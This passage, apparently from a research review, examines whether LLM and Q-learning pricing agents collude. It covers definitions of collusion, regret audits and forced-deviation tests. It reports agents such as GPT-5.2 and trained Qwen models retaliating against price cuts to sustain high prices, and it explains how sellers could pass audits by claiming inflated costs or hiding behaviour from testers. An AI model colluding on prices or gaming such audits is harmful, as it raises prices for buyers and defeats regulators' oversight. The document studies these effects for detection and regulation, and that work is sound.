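Bichler and colleagues also tested which features of an LLM agent's set-up affect prices most. They began with agents like those of Fish and colleagues, which choose a price every period after seeing the full history, including the rival's prices. Prices stayed high when the agents were restricted to a list of 21 prices or asked for a probability for each price instead of a single choice. Of the single changes, hiding the rival's prices and replacing the full history with a summary lowered prices most. The share of the agents' notes that discussed the rival was 96% to 99% with the full history and visible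 rival prices, and 3% to 6% with a summary and hidden prices.

This supports Keppo and colleagues' finding on data access and suggests another reason why studies of LLM pricing disagree. Two experiments can use the same model and market but give the agents different information about the past. Each variation had five runs, and results differed widely between runs, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than their size.

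### Telling agents not to collude

Prompts can lower prices as well as raise them. When Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, without saying how, the average price of two patient agents fell from 2.312 to 1.044, barely above the cost of 1. With one patient and one impatient agent, it fell from 1.999 to 1.052. When one agent had less data, it fell from 2.087 to 1.444, just below the Nash price.

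This effect is far larger than the one Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found in their quantity market, where a written ban left the average collusion tier almost unchanged. The scoring partly explains the difference, because an agent in that market could obey the ban and still reach a high tier by specialising in its cheaper product. In a price-setting market, cutting its price is an obvious way for an agent to avoid any appearance of collusion.

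GPT-5-mini went too low, however, charging 1.044, a price at which each firm earns about a tenth of its Nash equilibrium profit. A business would have little reason to give its pricing agent such an instruction voluntarily, and Keppo and colleagues doubt that an authority could check whether it had. The price is also almost identical to the 1.046 that two impatient agents charged without the instruction. Both prompts seem to have led the model to price near cost, so the experiment does not show that it can distinguish collusion from ordinary profitable pricing.

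## When a high score counts as collusion

Two firms that each make 25 units in the symmetric linear market, where both have a cost of 50, score 1 on every version of the collusion index. Each firm may be limiting its output because the other would retaliate against an increase, or neither may ever have tried making more. Economists disagree about whether the second case is collusion.

### Two definitions

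Abada, Harrington, Lambin and Meylahn (2024) define algorithmic collusion broadly, as a persistent supracompetitive outcome that learning algorithms produce without being designed to, according to *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2024). Under this definition, the algorithms should also be relevant to real markets. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) uses the term in much the same way, for learned prices above the one-period Nash level.

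The best argument for this definition is that buyers lose the same amount whatever the firms' reasons for producing less. Consumer surplus in the symmetric market is 1,111 per period at the Nash equilibrium and 625 when the firms share the monopoly output. A researcher can also apply the definition to the record of a finished run, without knowing how either agent would have behaved in other circumstances.

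Harrington, one of the four, had earlier defined collusion much more narrowly. In *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2019), he requires strategies that reward a firm for keeping to the supracompetitive outcome and punish it for departing. Such strategies produce high prices, but high prices can also have other causes, such as a price floor that firms persuade a government to impose. Harrington compares collusion to a contract that the parties must enforce themselves. The penalty must make deviation unprofitable, and the other firms must find it in their interest to carry it out. Tran and Yu also make enforcement the test of a cartel, citing Harrington and a 1984 paper by Green and Porter. In Green and Porter's model, firms that cannot see each other's output start a temporary price war when the market price falls too low.

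The strict definition distinguishes between high prices that look alike but differ in how likely they are to last. When two firms enforce a high price, a firm that undercuts it loses money and has reason to return to it. A price that is high only because neither firm has explored enough lasts until one of them tries a larger output and keeps the extra profit. The strict definition also excludes high prices that result from incompetence. In Lee's markets with four GPT-5 nano agents, prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that the firms earned less than at the Nash equilibrium. Under the broad definition, this outcome is collusion if it persists, even though no cartel would aim for it.

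However, a price can last without being enforced. Some of Lee's Gemini agents held an unprofitable price of 3.00 to the end of the run. The broad definition is therefore better for measuring harm to buyers, while the strict one is better for explaining why a price is high and judging whether it would survive a challenge.

### How patient a colluding firm must be

Whether a punishment deters a firm from deviating depends on how much it gains by doing so. If its rival makes 25 units in the symmetric market, the firm's best response is to make 50 − 25/2 = 37.5 units.

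| | Outputs | Price | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both keep to the monopoly output** | 25 and 25 | 75 | 625 and 625 |
| **One firm deviates** | 37.5 and 25 | 68.75 | 703.1 and 468.8 |
| **Nash equilibrium** | 33.3 and 33.3 | 66.7 | 555.6 and 555.6 |

The deviating firm gains 78.1 once. If both firms then return to the Nash quantities for ever, it loses 69.4 in every later period. The threat deters if

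69.4 × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 78.1,

so δ/(1 − δ) must be at least 9/8, and the discount factor δ at least 9/17, or about 0.53.

This threshold applies only to sharing the full monopoly profit under a threat of permanent Nash play. Other arrangements need more patience or less.

| Output that each firm keeps to | What follows a deviation | Lowest δ that deters it |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | Nash quantities for ever | 0.53 |
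| 25 | Nash quantities for two periods, then 25 again | 0.67 |
| 25 | Nash quantities for one period, then 25 again | None |
| 25 | 40 units each for one period, then 25 again | 0.35 |
| 30 | Nash quantities for ever | 0.22 |

In the fourth row, a firm that refuses to take part in the punishment faces it again in the next period, which is enough to make the firm comply. The last row shows that impatient firms can still enforce a mild restriction of output. A pair of LLM agents with an output index of 0.40 may therefore be enforcing such a restriction, even if they are too impatient to sustain the monopoly outcome.

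The third row shows that retaliation can be too weak to deter deviation. Harrington's example of a collusive algorithm has the same weakness. Each firm charges a high price if both firms charged the same price in the last period, and a low price otherwise. Each earns 4 when both prices are high and 2 when both are low, while a firm that undercuts a high price earns 6. A firm that undercuts therefore gains 2 now and loses 2 in the next period, after which both return to the high price. With these profits, a firm that discounts the future at all does better by undercutting, although Harrington says that firms will keep to this algorithm if they care enough about the future. On the strict definition, a researcher has to show both that the rival responds and that the response makes the deviation unprofitable.

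### What a best response looks like

Prices in the logit market are strategic complements, so a firm that considers only current profit also lowers its price when its rival does, which looks like mild retaliation. Tran and Yu calculate that such a firm lowers its price by 0.29 to 0.44 for each unit of the rival's cut, depending on the prices and the size of the cut. Only a larger response is evidence of punishment.

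Ignoring the baseline can produce a false finding of collusion. Fish and colleagues found that an agent's price tended to be higher when its rival's previous price was higher, which they took as consistent with punishment. Tran and Yu ran the same set-up with the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b and told the agents that only the current period counted. These agents had no reason to punish, yet the coefficient on the rival's previous price was 0.21, about twice the highest value Fish and colleagues found.

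Firms in real markets can also raise their prices together without colluding. Harrington gives the example of petrol stations, which do so when the wholesale price goes up. Most of the simulated duopolies have constant costs, so this explanation does not apply to them.

Best responses are easier to tell from punishment when firms choose quantities. In the linear market, a firm that always plays its best response gives way by half a unit for each unit its rival adds. A firm that makes more because its rival made more is doing the opposite, so expansion in answer to expansion is clearer evidence of punishment than a price cut in answer to a price cut. (This does not hold in the constant-elasticity market of Deshpande and Jacobson, where a best response also rises with the rival's output below the Nash level.)

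A test should compare what a firm produces after its rival deviates with what it would have produced if the rival had not. Suppose a firm has been making 25 units and increases its output to 31.25 after its rival jumps to 37.5. The new output is the firm's best response, but it would have stayed at 25 if the rival had not moved. Its restraint depended on the rival's, and a firm that always played its best response would not have been making 25 units.

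An agent can still expand its output for an innocent reason. If it did not know that larger quantities were profitable, it might see its rival's market share grow and copy the rival. Whether this counts as enforcement depends on what the strict definition requires. Harrington writes of a mutual understanding among the firms. Tran and Yu require only that the response exceed the baseline and make deviation unprofitable, so simply copying the rival can qualify. Their version is easier to test because it needs no evidence about what an agent understands.

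### The dispute over Q-learning

Researchers have argued for years about whether Q-learning firms collude in the strict sense. The main evidence that they do comes from Calvano and colleagues, who forced one firm to deviate by cutting its price. The rival cut its price in response, and the deviation was almost never profitable. Tran and Yu repeated this test in the same market. The rival's price cut was 1.3 times the size of the deviator's, about three times the top of the best-response range, and the deviator lost money. In a simpler market, *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) also finds that Q-learning firms learn to punish price cuts. The most successful firms in that market learned "win-stay, lose-shift", the strategy game theorists associate with Harrington's example.

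In a 2022 paper, later published in a journal as *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel examined Calvano and colleagues' algorithm in detail and concluded that the simulations "do not give sufficient evidence" that such algorithms systematically learn collusive strategies. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) describe two related criticisms in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*. Abada and Lambin (2023) showed that seemingly collusive prices could come from imperfect exploration rather than sophisticated strategy, and Banchio and Mantegazza (2023) traced them to a statistical link between algorithms that learn side by side.

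Poor exploration can keep prices high because a Q-learning firm updates only its estimate of the value of the action it has just taken. If a good action happens to do badly the first few times, its estimated value falls, the firm stops choosing it, and the estimate stays wrong.

Tran and Yu found this problem in their simulated financial market, where traders with private information make more profit jointly if each trades less aggressively. Q-learning traders moved 86% of the way from the Nash equilibrium to the cartel outcome. But when Tran and Yu forced one trader to trade more aggressively, the other did not react, and the deviation raised the first trader's profit by 23% of its one-period Nash profit. Traders that counted only current profit, and so could not be deterred by punishment, traded even less aggressively. Random noise had given aggressive trades low scores early on, and the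 algorithms had stopped making them. The effect disappeared when the algorithms also updated the scores of actions they had not taken, using what those actions would have earned.

The same kind of algorithm can therefore punish deviations in one market and merely fail to explore in another. There is good evidence of punishment in the pricing market of Calvano and colleagues, but it does not show that Q-learning firms punish deviations in every market where they score highly. Tran and Yu also note that researchers still disagree about what responses to forced deviations reveal.

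Learning and punishment can be complementary explanations. In Wang and Wu's theory, if firms are patient enough, remember enough and observe the market accurately enough, every outcome of learning that survives in the long run gives each firm more than the Cournot–Nash profit. These outcomes are also approximate equilibria of the repeated game, so no firm can gain much by deviating. Firms reach such an outcome by learning and stay there because of how the others would respond to a deviation.

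High prices can also arise without mistakes or punishment. Hansen, Misra and Pai describe a model by Brown and MacKay in which firms know the true demand but update their prices at different times. Equilibrium prices can then differ from the usual Nash prices.

### What the law can reach

American law uses neither definition. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. As Harrington explains, supracompetitive prices and collusion in his sense are both legal. The process by which firms agree to collude is illegal, and courts almost always look for evidence that the firms communicated. One reason is that nobody can observe managers' thoughts to see whether a price rise is part of a collusive strategy. Another is that, in Judge Stephen Breyer's words, it is "close to impossible to devise a judicially enforceable remedy", because a court can hardly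 order a firm to ignore how its competitors are likely to react.

On this reading, two LLM agents that punish each other's price cuts without exchanging a message break no law. Sethi (2026) disagrees in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, arguing that the reasons for tolerating tacit collusion between people do not apply to algorithms, and that existing antitrust law can reach tacit collusion between algorithms. Brambilla (2025), in *Algorithmic Tacit Collusion*, sees gaps in the EU treaty's main prohibition, Article 101, when systems learn to coordinate by themselves. Fisher (2025) reports no consensus yet on whether existing antitrust law covers such cases. Harrington notes that some countries, though not the United States, prohibit excessive prices as such, which could cover high prices whatever their cause.

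An algorithm is easier to examine than a manager. Hartline and colleagues describe Harrington's proposal to ban pricing algorithms with certain properties, which a regulator could look for by reading the code or running the algorithm on simulated inputs. The proposal fits the strict definition, but they doubt it would work well, because a neural network's behaviour is hard to predict from its code and a test can cover only a tiny fraction of the situations an algorithm may encounter. They also cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a warning that companies can hide a product's bad behaviour from testers.

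The right remedy depends on why prices are high. If agents punish price cuts, a regulator could make the cuts harder to detect by limiting what each agent sees of its rival's prices. If the agents have misjudged demand, this may do nothing, and better data or a better algorithm would help more. The two remedies can conflict, because data on a rival's prices helps an agent both to learn about demand and to notice when the rival cuts its price.

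A regulator can penalise outcomes without identifying their cause. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) tests a penalty based on expected damages, which is heaviest when LLM sellers keep prices above the Nash level for a sustained period and fades as prices fall back. However, the regulator needs the correct benchmark. In the linear market, if both firms have a cost of 50 but the regulator believes their cost is 40, it will calculate a Nash price of 60 and penalise firms for charging the true Nash price of 66.7.

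### Auditing a firm by its regret

Hartline and colleagues propose a third approach, which requires neither a market benchmark nor knowledge of anyone's strategy. It asks whether a seller could have earned more by changing its own prices, given what everyone else did. The forgone profit is the seller's regret. They use a version called calibrated regret, or swap regret:

regret = the largest average of [profit at σ(p) − profit at p] over all periods.

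Here p is the price the seller charged, and σ is any rule that replaces one price with another, such as "charge 1.70 whenever you charged 1.90". A seller counts as plausibly non-collusive if its regret approaches zero as the number of periods grows. Known algorithms achieve this whatever the other sellers do, so a firm can always comply. If all sellers comply, the outcome is fully competitive, according to the account of this work in *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025).

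A simpler test would compare the seller's profit only with what it could have earned at one fixed price. Hartline and colleagues give an example that this test would miss. Two sellers have costs of 0.10 and 0.20 and competitive prices of about 0.50 and 0.55. Seller 2 charges 0.66. Seller 1 can recognise buyers who value both products at 0.50 or less, and charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66. No single price would earn seller 1 more, but it would earn more by charging 0.60 whenever it now charges 0.66, and calibrated regret detects this.

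In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) show that the simpler test can fail even when no seller has private information. In their example, both sellers pass it while charging supracompetitive prices in a constant fraction of periods.

The audit is for sellers that set prices, but applying its calculation to the symmetric Cournot market shows how the audit differs from the two definitions.

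| Firm's behaviour | Rival's behaviour | Price | Broad definition | Strict definition | Firm's regret per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes 25, and the Nash quantity for ever after a deviation | The same | 75 | Collusion | Collusion, if δ is at least 0.53 | 78.1 |
| Makes 25 whatever happens | The same | 75 | Collusion | No collusion | 78.1 |
| Makes 50 whatever happens | Plays its best response, 25 | 62.5 | No collusion | No collusion | 78.1 |
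| Makes 33.3 | The same | 66.7 | No collusion | No collusion | 0 |

Regret is the same in the first two rows, so it cannot show whether anyone enforces the high price. In the third row, the firm commits to a large output to make its rival produce less, and buyers pay less than at the Nash equilibrium. An audit would wrongly flag the firm because it would earn more by making 37.5 units if its rival stayed at 25.

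To audit a real seller, a regulator needs to know the price charged in each period, the amount sold and the probabilities with which the algorithm chose among its possible prices. It also needs a plausible range for the seller's cost, but not the rivals' prices, the demand equation or the code. The regulator uses the random variation in the seller's own prices to estimate how much it would have sold at other prices. For example, if the algorithm charged 1.70 in a random 5% of periods, the regulator can multiply the sales in those periods by 20 to estimate total sales had the seller always charged 1.70.

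In the original audit, every possible price must have some chance of being chosen in every period. Hartline, Wang and Zhang remove this requirement by assuming the worst about prices the seller never tries. The regulator uses the highest regret compatible with the data, so a seller cannot pass by withholding information. If the probabilities of the algorithm choosing each price are unavailable, the regulator can approximate them from the prices charged over a short stretch of time, provided the algorithm changes slowly.

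Both versions need a lot of data, so they suit busy online markets better than a run of 50 or 300 periods. In a simulated duopoly, though, the researcher knows the demand equation and can compute regret directly. Fish and colleagues recorded an average price of 1.689 in the logit market under their undercutting prompt. If both firms always charged that price, either could raise its current profit by about 5% by charging 1.567 instead.

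A seller can also fail the audit through incompetence. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes that algorithms can fail the test either by making statistical mistakes or by learning collusive strategies such as tit-for-tat, which copies the rival's last move. Hartline, Wang and Zhang consider this acceptable because good algorithms are readily available and a firm has no sound business reason to use one that fails to optimise. That is a reasonable position for a regulator, but a researcher studying whether two LLM agents are colluding still needs to distinguish mistakes from collusive strategies.

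The audit guarantees competitive prices only if it covers every seller. Hartline, Wang and Zhang discuss work by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, who showed that a seller with vanishing regret can still charge supracompetitive prices if its rival manipulates it without making any threat. The first seller passes the audit, but the manipulator fails because its regret does not vanish.

The most serious weakness is that the regulator doesn't know a seller's exact cost, so the seller passes if its regret is low for any cost in the plausible range. Hartline, Wang and Zhang tested Q-learning sellers that had reached supracompetitive prices. The audit flagged them when the cost range was narrow, but their estimated regret became low when the range extended far above the true cost. In the linear market, 25 units would be a best response to 25 units if a firm's cost were 62.5 instead of 50. A regulator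 who accepted 62.5 as plausible would therefore pass two firms that were sharing the full monopoly profit. Hartline, Wang and Zhang suggest investigating the particular market to narrow the range, and mention that third-party pricing software could be required to log the costs its users enter.

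## Forcing a deviation to see whether it is punished

A firm's regret measures the profit it passed up, but not what its rival would have done if the firm had tried to earn more. In a simulation, a researcher can find out by making the firm deviate. Calvano and colleagues did this with Q-learning firms whose strategies had stopped changing. LLM agents are harder to test, because they choose partly at random and may still be changing their prices when the run ends. Tran and Yu deal with both problems by forcing a deviation in only one of two copies of the same market and then comparing the two.

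### One market in two copies

The test has six steps.

1. Save a running market, including both agents' histories and notes.
2. Make two copies with the same random seeds, the numbers that determine the random part of every later reply.
3. In one copy, replace one firm's price for a single period, either with a price 10% lower or with the firm's best response to its rival.
4. Let both copies continue for four to eight more periods, with both agents choosing freely again.
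5. Subtract the rival's price in the copy with the deviation from its price in the other copy, and divide by the size of the cut. This is the response per unit.
6. Compare the deviating firm's profit in the two copies, discounting later periods by 0.95 each.

Suppose both firms charge 1.81 in the logit market, and the program cuts firm A's price to 1.63 for one period. If firm B charges 1.63 in the next period of the copy with the cut, but 1.81 in the copy without it, its response is 1 per unit of A's cut, a full match. A gains 0.18 of one period's Nash profit from the cut. If B then matches the cut for one period while A is already back at 1.81, A ends up 0.24 worse off than if it had not cut. If B cuts its price only as much as a best responder would, 0.43 per unit, A breaks even.

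The second copy is necessary because prices may be changing even without a deviation. In two of the eight GPT-5.2 runs, prices were still falling at the end. Someone who compared only the rival's prices before and after a deviation would mistake that fall for punishment. Comparing the two copies avoids this error because the fall appears in both and cancels out.

Tran and Yu also ran the test without any deviation, because the two copies must agree in that case. With an open-weight model on their own machines, the copies made identical choices in 94% to 98% of calls. With OpenAI's interface, which follows seeds only approximately, they did so in 23% to 45% of calls. In both cases the average difference between the copies was indistinguishable from zero, so inexact seeding makes the results noisier but does not bias them.

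### Agents that cannot collude and agents told to punish

An agent can respond strongly to a price cut without colluding, so Tran and Yu repeat the test with placebos, which are agents that have no reason to collude. The main placebo is told that only the current period's profit counts. If it follows a price cut as closely as the ordinary agent does, the ordinary agent's response is probably a habit.

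Like Fish and colleagues, they also change the currency unit, here by multiplying every price and cost by ten. Every equilibrium has a counterpart in the new unit with the same price index. One small model that they had trained against copies of itself charged 1.50 when its unit cost was 1, close to the Nash price of 1.473. When its unit cost was 10, it charged 10.50, although the Nash price was then 14.73. Its price index fell from 0.06 to −0.94 because it had learned to add 0.50 to its cost.

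However, agents may still punish deviations even if the index changes when the units do. A repeated game has many equilibria, so two agents might settle on a different one after the change and then enforce it. Changing the units gives better evidence of how agents pick a price than of what they would do to defend it.

The last check is to run the test on agents known to punish. Tran and Yu told agents running on the open-weight model Qwen3-8B to charge the monopoly price and to answer a cut by charging the Nash price for one period. A best-response deviation lowers the price by 0.263, from 1.925 to 1.662, and the prescribed punishment lowers the rival's price by 0.452. The rival should therefore cut its price by 1.72 per unit of the deviator's cut, which is what they measured. Q-learning firms cut their prices by 1.30 per unit. The deviation lost money in both cases.

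The test can miss an agent's willingness to punish if the agent cannot see the deviation. In the simulated financial market, traders who were instructed to punish and could see each other's orders changed how aggressively they traded by 0.34 in response to a deviation. When they saw only total orders, which included random orders from other traders, they often punished when nobody had deviated, and their response to a real deviation was 0.06, within the margin of error. A finding of no response is therefore weak evidence that an agent would not punish, unless it had a fair chance of noticing the deviation.

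### Most prompted models do not punish

The first set of results comes from six open-weight models, one of them tested both with and without reasoning. They ran in the logit market with a short prompt that asked for maximum total profit. The last column shows the response to a best-response deviation. For each unit of that deviation, a firm maximising current profit would move 0.29 to 0.43 in the same direction.

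| Model | Price index | Price index, prices × 10 | Response per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.02 | 1.87 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.86 | 0.98 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.96 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| Phi-4 | 0.85 | −0.09 | 0.03 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.26 | −0.19 | – |

(OLMo-2-13B already priced close to its best response, so the deviation was too small to give a meaningful ratio.)

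Several of these models set prices that look like those of a successful cartel, but changing the currency unit moved six of the seven indices. Phi-4's price fell from near the monopoly level to slightly below the Nash level. A researcher who had used only one currency unit could have reported either strong collusion or none, depending on the unit.

Only Qwen3-32B followed a deviation by more than a best responder would, and its response in the placebo was almost the same, at 0.48 per unit. Another test suggests that Qwen3-32B agents copy prices out of habit, which would lead them to follow a cut too. Against a rival that always charged the monopoly price, they often matched it, although undercutting would have been more profitable. Their response to the deviation was not a deterrent here, since a 10% cut raised the deviating firm's profit by 0.45.

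Tran and Yu ran agents on gpt-oss-20b in the set-up of Fish and colleagues. The agents priced near the Nash level. When Tran and Yu forced a rival's price down by 10%, the agents cut their own by 0.23 for each unit of the rival's cut, whereas a best responder would have cut by 0.41. The placebo, which had reproduced the regression evidence for punishment, cut by only 0.21. When the model had more room to reason, its regression coefficient was 0.11, about the same as GPT-4's in the original study, but it cut its price by only 0.05 per unit, with a margin of error of 0.18.

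None of this shows that GPT-4 didn't punish, because nobody has put GPT-4 through the forced test.

The agents' replies are no more reliable as evidence of punishment. Agents on the open-weight models mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16% of their replies, but none of these agents retaliated.

### An agent that punishes but rarely colludes

GPT-5.2 was the exception among the nine prompted models. After a 10% cut, it lowered its price by 1.01 per unit in the next period, compared with 0.37 for a best responder. The estimate comes from 24 forced cuts, three in each of eight runs. Cuts within a run are not independent, but the lower bound is still 0.77 when each run is treated as a single observation. The placebo lowered its price by 0.45 per unit, about as much as a best responder would.

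Nine of the agents' 16 final plans contained a rule for matching a lower price, and one told the agent to "match the cut immediately next round (do not undercut)". An agent in another run stated a goal of keeping "the stable $1.81 focal equilibrium".

Yet only two of the eight runs were cartel-like. Readiness to punish is evidently not enough to bring two firms to a profitable price, and it can even keep them at one that is too high. In the run where both firms settled at about 2.56, far above the monopoly price, both would have gained by charging less, but one agent planned to match any meaningful cut and then return to 2.56.

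Tran and Yu forced six more cuts in each of the two cartel-like runs. The rival matched them almost exactly, with responses of 0.99 and 1.01. They then rebuilt one of these markets with the same prices, history and notes, but gave the agent a goal that counted only the current period. The average response dropped to 0.40, close to the 0.43 of a best responder. The agent could still read its plan to match cuts but no longer followed it. This is the best evidence that GPT-5.2 punishes cuts for future profit and not because it copies a number in the prompt, although it rests on four cuts in one run that the researchers picked after seeing the results.

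The profit figures are less convincing. The cuts cost the deviating firm 0.28 and 0.41 on average in the two cartel-like runs, but they also cost it 0.29 when the rival was the placebo, which did not punish. Some of the loss comes from the deviating agent itself, which behaves differently after a forced cut. Across all eight runs, the deviator's gain was too noisy to distinguish from zero. Tran and Yu therefore judge GPT-5.2 by the size of its response, which establishes retaliation. The claim that retaliation makes cutting unprofitable is better supported by the calculation for a price of 1.81 than by the measured losses.

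### Two pairs with the same prices

The most important result comes from agents that Tran and Yu trained themselves. They used reinforcement learning, which lets a model try out prices and makes the ones that earned more profit more likely. The model was Qwen3-0.6B, which is tiny by current standards. It learned against one of two scripted rivals:

- **A copier** charged whatever the agent had charged in the previous period (tit-for-tat).
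- **A cheater** charged the monopoly price but, from the third period on, cut it by 10% to 25% about half the time. Only a costly price war would make it stop for a while.

After training, each agent faced a copy of itself. The table shows the first training run of each kind.

| | Trained against the copier | Trained against the cheater |
|---|---|---|
| Usual price of both firms | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Profit relative to Nash | 1.50 | 1.49 |
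| Response to a 10% cut, per unit | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Deviator's gain from the cut | +0.39 | −0.18 |

Both pairs charged twice their cost, a round number slightly above the monopoly price, and earned practically the same profit. They would look equally collusive on any score based on prices, profits or consumer surplus. A regression could not distinguish them either, because the prices hardly ever change. But a firm in the first pair could cut its price and keep the extra profit, while a firm in the second would lose money by doing so.

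The training explains the difference. The copier never cuts its price first, so the agent trained against it learned that its own cuts would reduce its later profits, but never had to respond to a rival that cut first. Tran and Yu describe this agent as deterred. The cheater goes back to the monopoly price after a cut, so an agent that has just copied the cut has the lower price and takes the cheater's customers. The agent trained against the cheater learned to copy prices in order to exploit it. When both firms use such an agent, this copying enforces a high price, although nobody trained the agent to do that.

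The difference also appears in a mixed market. When the other firm cut its price, the cheater-trained firm matched the cut, and the other firm lost 0.49. When the cheater-trained firm cut its price, its rival did not respond, and the cheater-trained firm gained 0.40. To check that the high price itself did not cause the copying, Tran and Yu held both firms at 2.00 for eight periods before forcing a cut. The cheater-trained agent again matched the full cut. An agent trained against the same cheater but rewarded only for current profit lowered its price by 0.11.

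How often such training leads to enforcement is much less certain. In nine training runs against the cheater, seven pairs kept their price well above the Nash level, but only four made a 10% cut unprofitable. Two of the four did so narrowly, and one of those results reversed when the researchers repeated the test. In the remaining two of the nine runs, prices fell to cost or below, even though these agents had done about as well as the others in training. With only nine runs, the true share of enforcing pairs could be from 14% to 79%.

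The punishment was also weak. In the first run, price cuts of 2% and 5% were profitable, while a cut of 20% lost 1.22. Since the price of 2.00 was above the monopoly level, a small cut that the rival matches moves both firms closer to the price that maximizes their joint profit. Multiplying prices by ten produced more failures, including a drop in the index of the second run's pair from 1.17 to −1.03.

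None of these agents learned the price war that would have stopped the cheater, although it would have raised their profit. In each run, they tried it only 5 to 23 times in roughly 40,000 replies to a price cut, so training had little to reinforce. When Tran and Yu replaced one reply in ten with a price low enough to count as a war, the model learned the strategy in all four runs, but in most of them it used it only in situations like those it had practised in. Q-learning firms, which experiment with every price, found the war in 49 of 50 runs, but needed thirty times as much experience. All the trained LLMs had at most 4 billion parameters and a few hundred rounds of training, so we can infer little from these failures about what a larger model could learn.

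### Deviations that last longer

A price cut that lasts one period is easy to test but may not be the most profitable way to cheat. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, tested this on 1,024 pairs of Q-learning firms in the market of Calvano and colleagues. A one-period undercut lost money in 92% of pairs, which confirmed the earlier result. They then froze each rival's strategy and calculated the most profitable plan against it, which could include repeated price cuts. That plan raised discounted profit by 17.5% on average, and at least one firm could gain in all but one pair.

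They conclude that prices stay high because the firms have stopped experimenting and never discover the better plan. Longer training shrank the gain from that plan, but it was still 10.4% in five pairs that kept learning until their strategies were stable.

To calculate this plan, a firm would need to know its rival's reply in all 225 possible situations. Retaliation against simple cuts might well deter a real firm that lacks such knowledge. But because such a plan exists, passing a one-period test does not make a pair of strategies an equilibrium. Researchers cannot do the same calculation for LLM agents, whose replies depend on pages of history and notes, but they could still try cuts that last for two periods, five periods or the rest of the run.

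Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also forced firms to raise their price. In 960 of the 1,024 pairs, the rival responded by cutting its own, much as it did after an undercut. Tran and Yu found the same in their Q-learning firms, which cut their price by 1.26 per unit of a rival's increase. A cartel would have little reason to punish a member for charging more, but this does not rule out enforcement, because in theory a strategy may punish any departure from the agreed price. In 914 pairs, though, the two fixed strategies led back to the same prices from every possible starting point, so the return to high prices after a cut, which looks like forgiveness, would have followed any disturbance. Q-learning firms are therefore a less clear example of known punishers than the agents with explicit instructions.

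A rival can also retaliate without deterring the deviation. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), the rival punished the forced deviation in about 20% of the simulations where it was profitable, but too weakly to make it unprofitable. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that Q-learning firms can hold supracompetitive prices without punishment under certain conditions, and learn to retaliate permanently under others. Knowing the type of algorithm is therefore not enough to tell whether it punishes deviations, so it has to be tested.

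The number of periods counted can determine whether a deviation looks profitable. Suppose two firms charge 2.00 and each copies the other's last price. If one firm cuts its price by 10% once, the two then take turns charging 1.80. The firm that deviated gains 0.395 in each period when it is cheaper and loses 0.434 in each period when it is not. With δ = 0.95, it is ahead by 0.20 after nine periods, but behind by 0.06 after eight and by 0.18 if the alternation continues forever. Researchers should report the running total for several lengths instead of a single sum.

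### The same test with quantities

The test also applies to Cournot competition, as in this hypothetical example for the symmetric linear market. Both firms have a cost of 50 and each makes 25 units, half the monopoly output. In one copy, the program makes firm A produce 37.5 units, its best response to 25, for one period. Afterwards A produces 25 in both copies.

| Firm B's rule | B's next output, no deviation | B's next output, after deviation | Response per extra unit | A's gain |
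|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to A's last output | 37.5 | 31.25 | −0.5 | +152.3 |
| 25 units whatever happens | 25 | 25 | 0 | +78.1 |
| Nash quantity for one period after a deviation | 25 | 33.3 | +0.67 | −20.8 |
| Copy A's last output | 25 | 37.5 | +1 | −70.3 |

The replies of a best responder and a punisher have opposite signs, so this test needs less precision than the one with prices. The first row also shows that the undeviated copy matters, because compared with its own earlier output of 25 units, a best responder would seem to have expanded by 6.25 units, like a punisher.

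How much A gains from deviating depends on what it does next. In the third row, A loses 20.8 because it goes straight back to 25 units while B is producing 33.3. If A also produced 33.3 units in that period and then returned to 25, it would gain 12.2. B follows the same rule in both cases, so the rule deters only a deviator that is not capable enough to find the better sequence. A researcher should therefore force A's later outputs as well, and try the most profitable sequence.

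Yao and colleagues came close to this test when they forced one agent to produce more. The other agent's response works out to 0.67 per unit, the same as a return to the Nash quantity, but the study had no copy of the run without the deviation for comparison.

In a divided market with two products, the natural deviation is to start selling the rival's product. If all costs are 50 and each firm makes 50 units of its own product, A's most profitable deviation is to add 25 units of B's. B can notice because its share of its own product's market falls from 100% to two thirds. A best responder would then cut its output of that product from 50 units to 37.5. A punisher might increase that output, or leave it unchanged and start selling A's product, so the researcher has to compare B's output of both products across the two copies.
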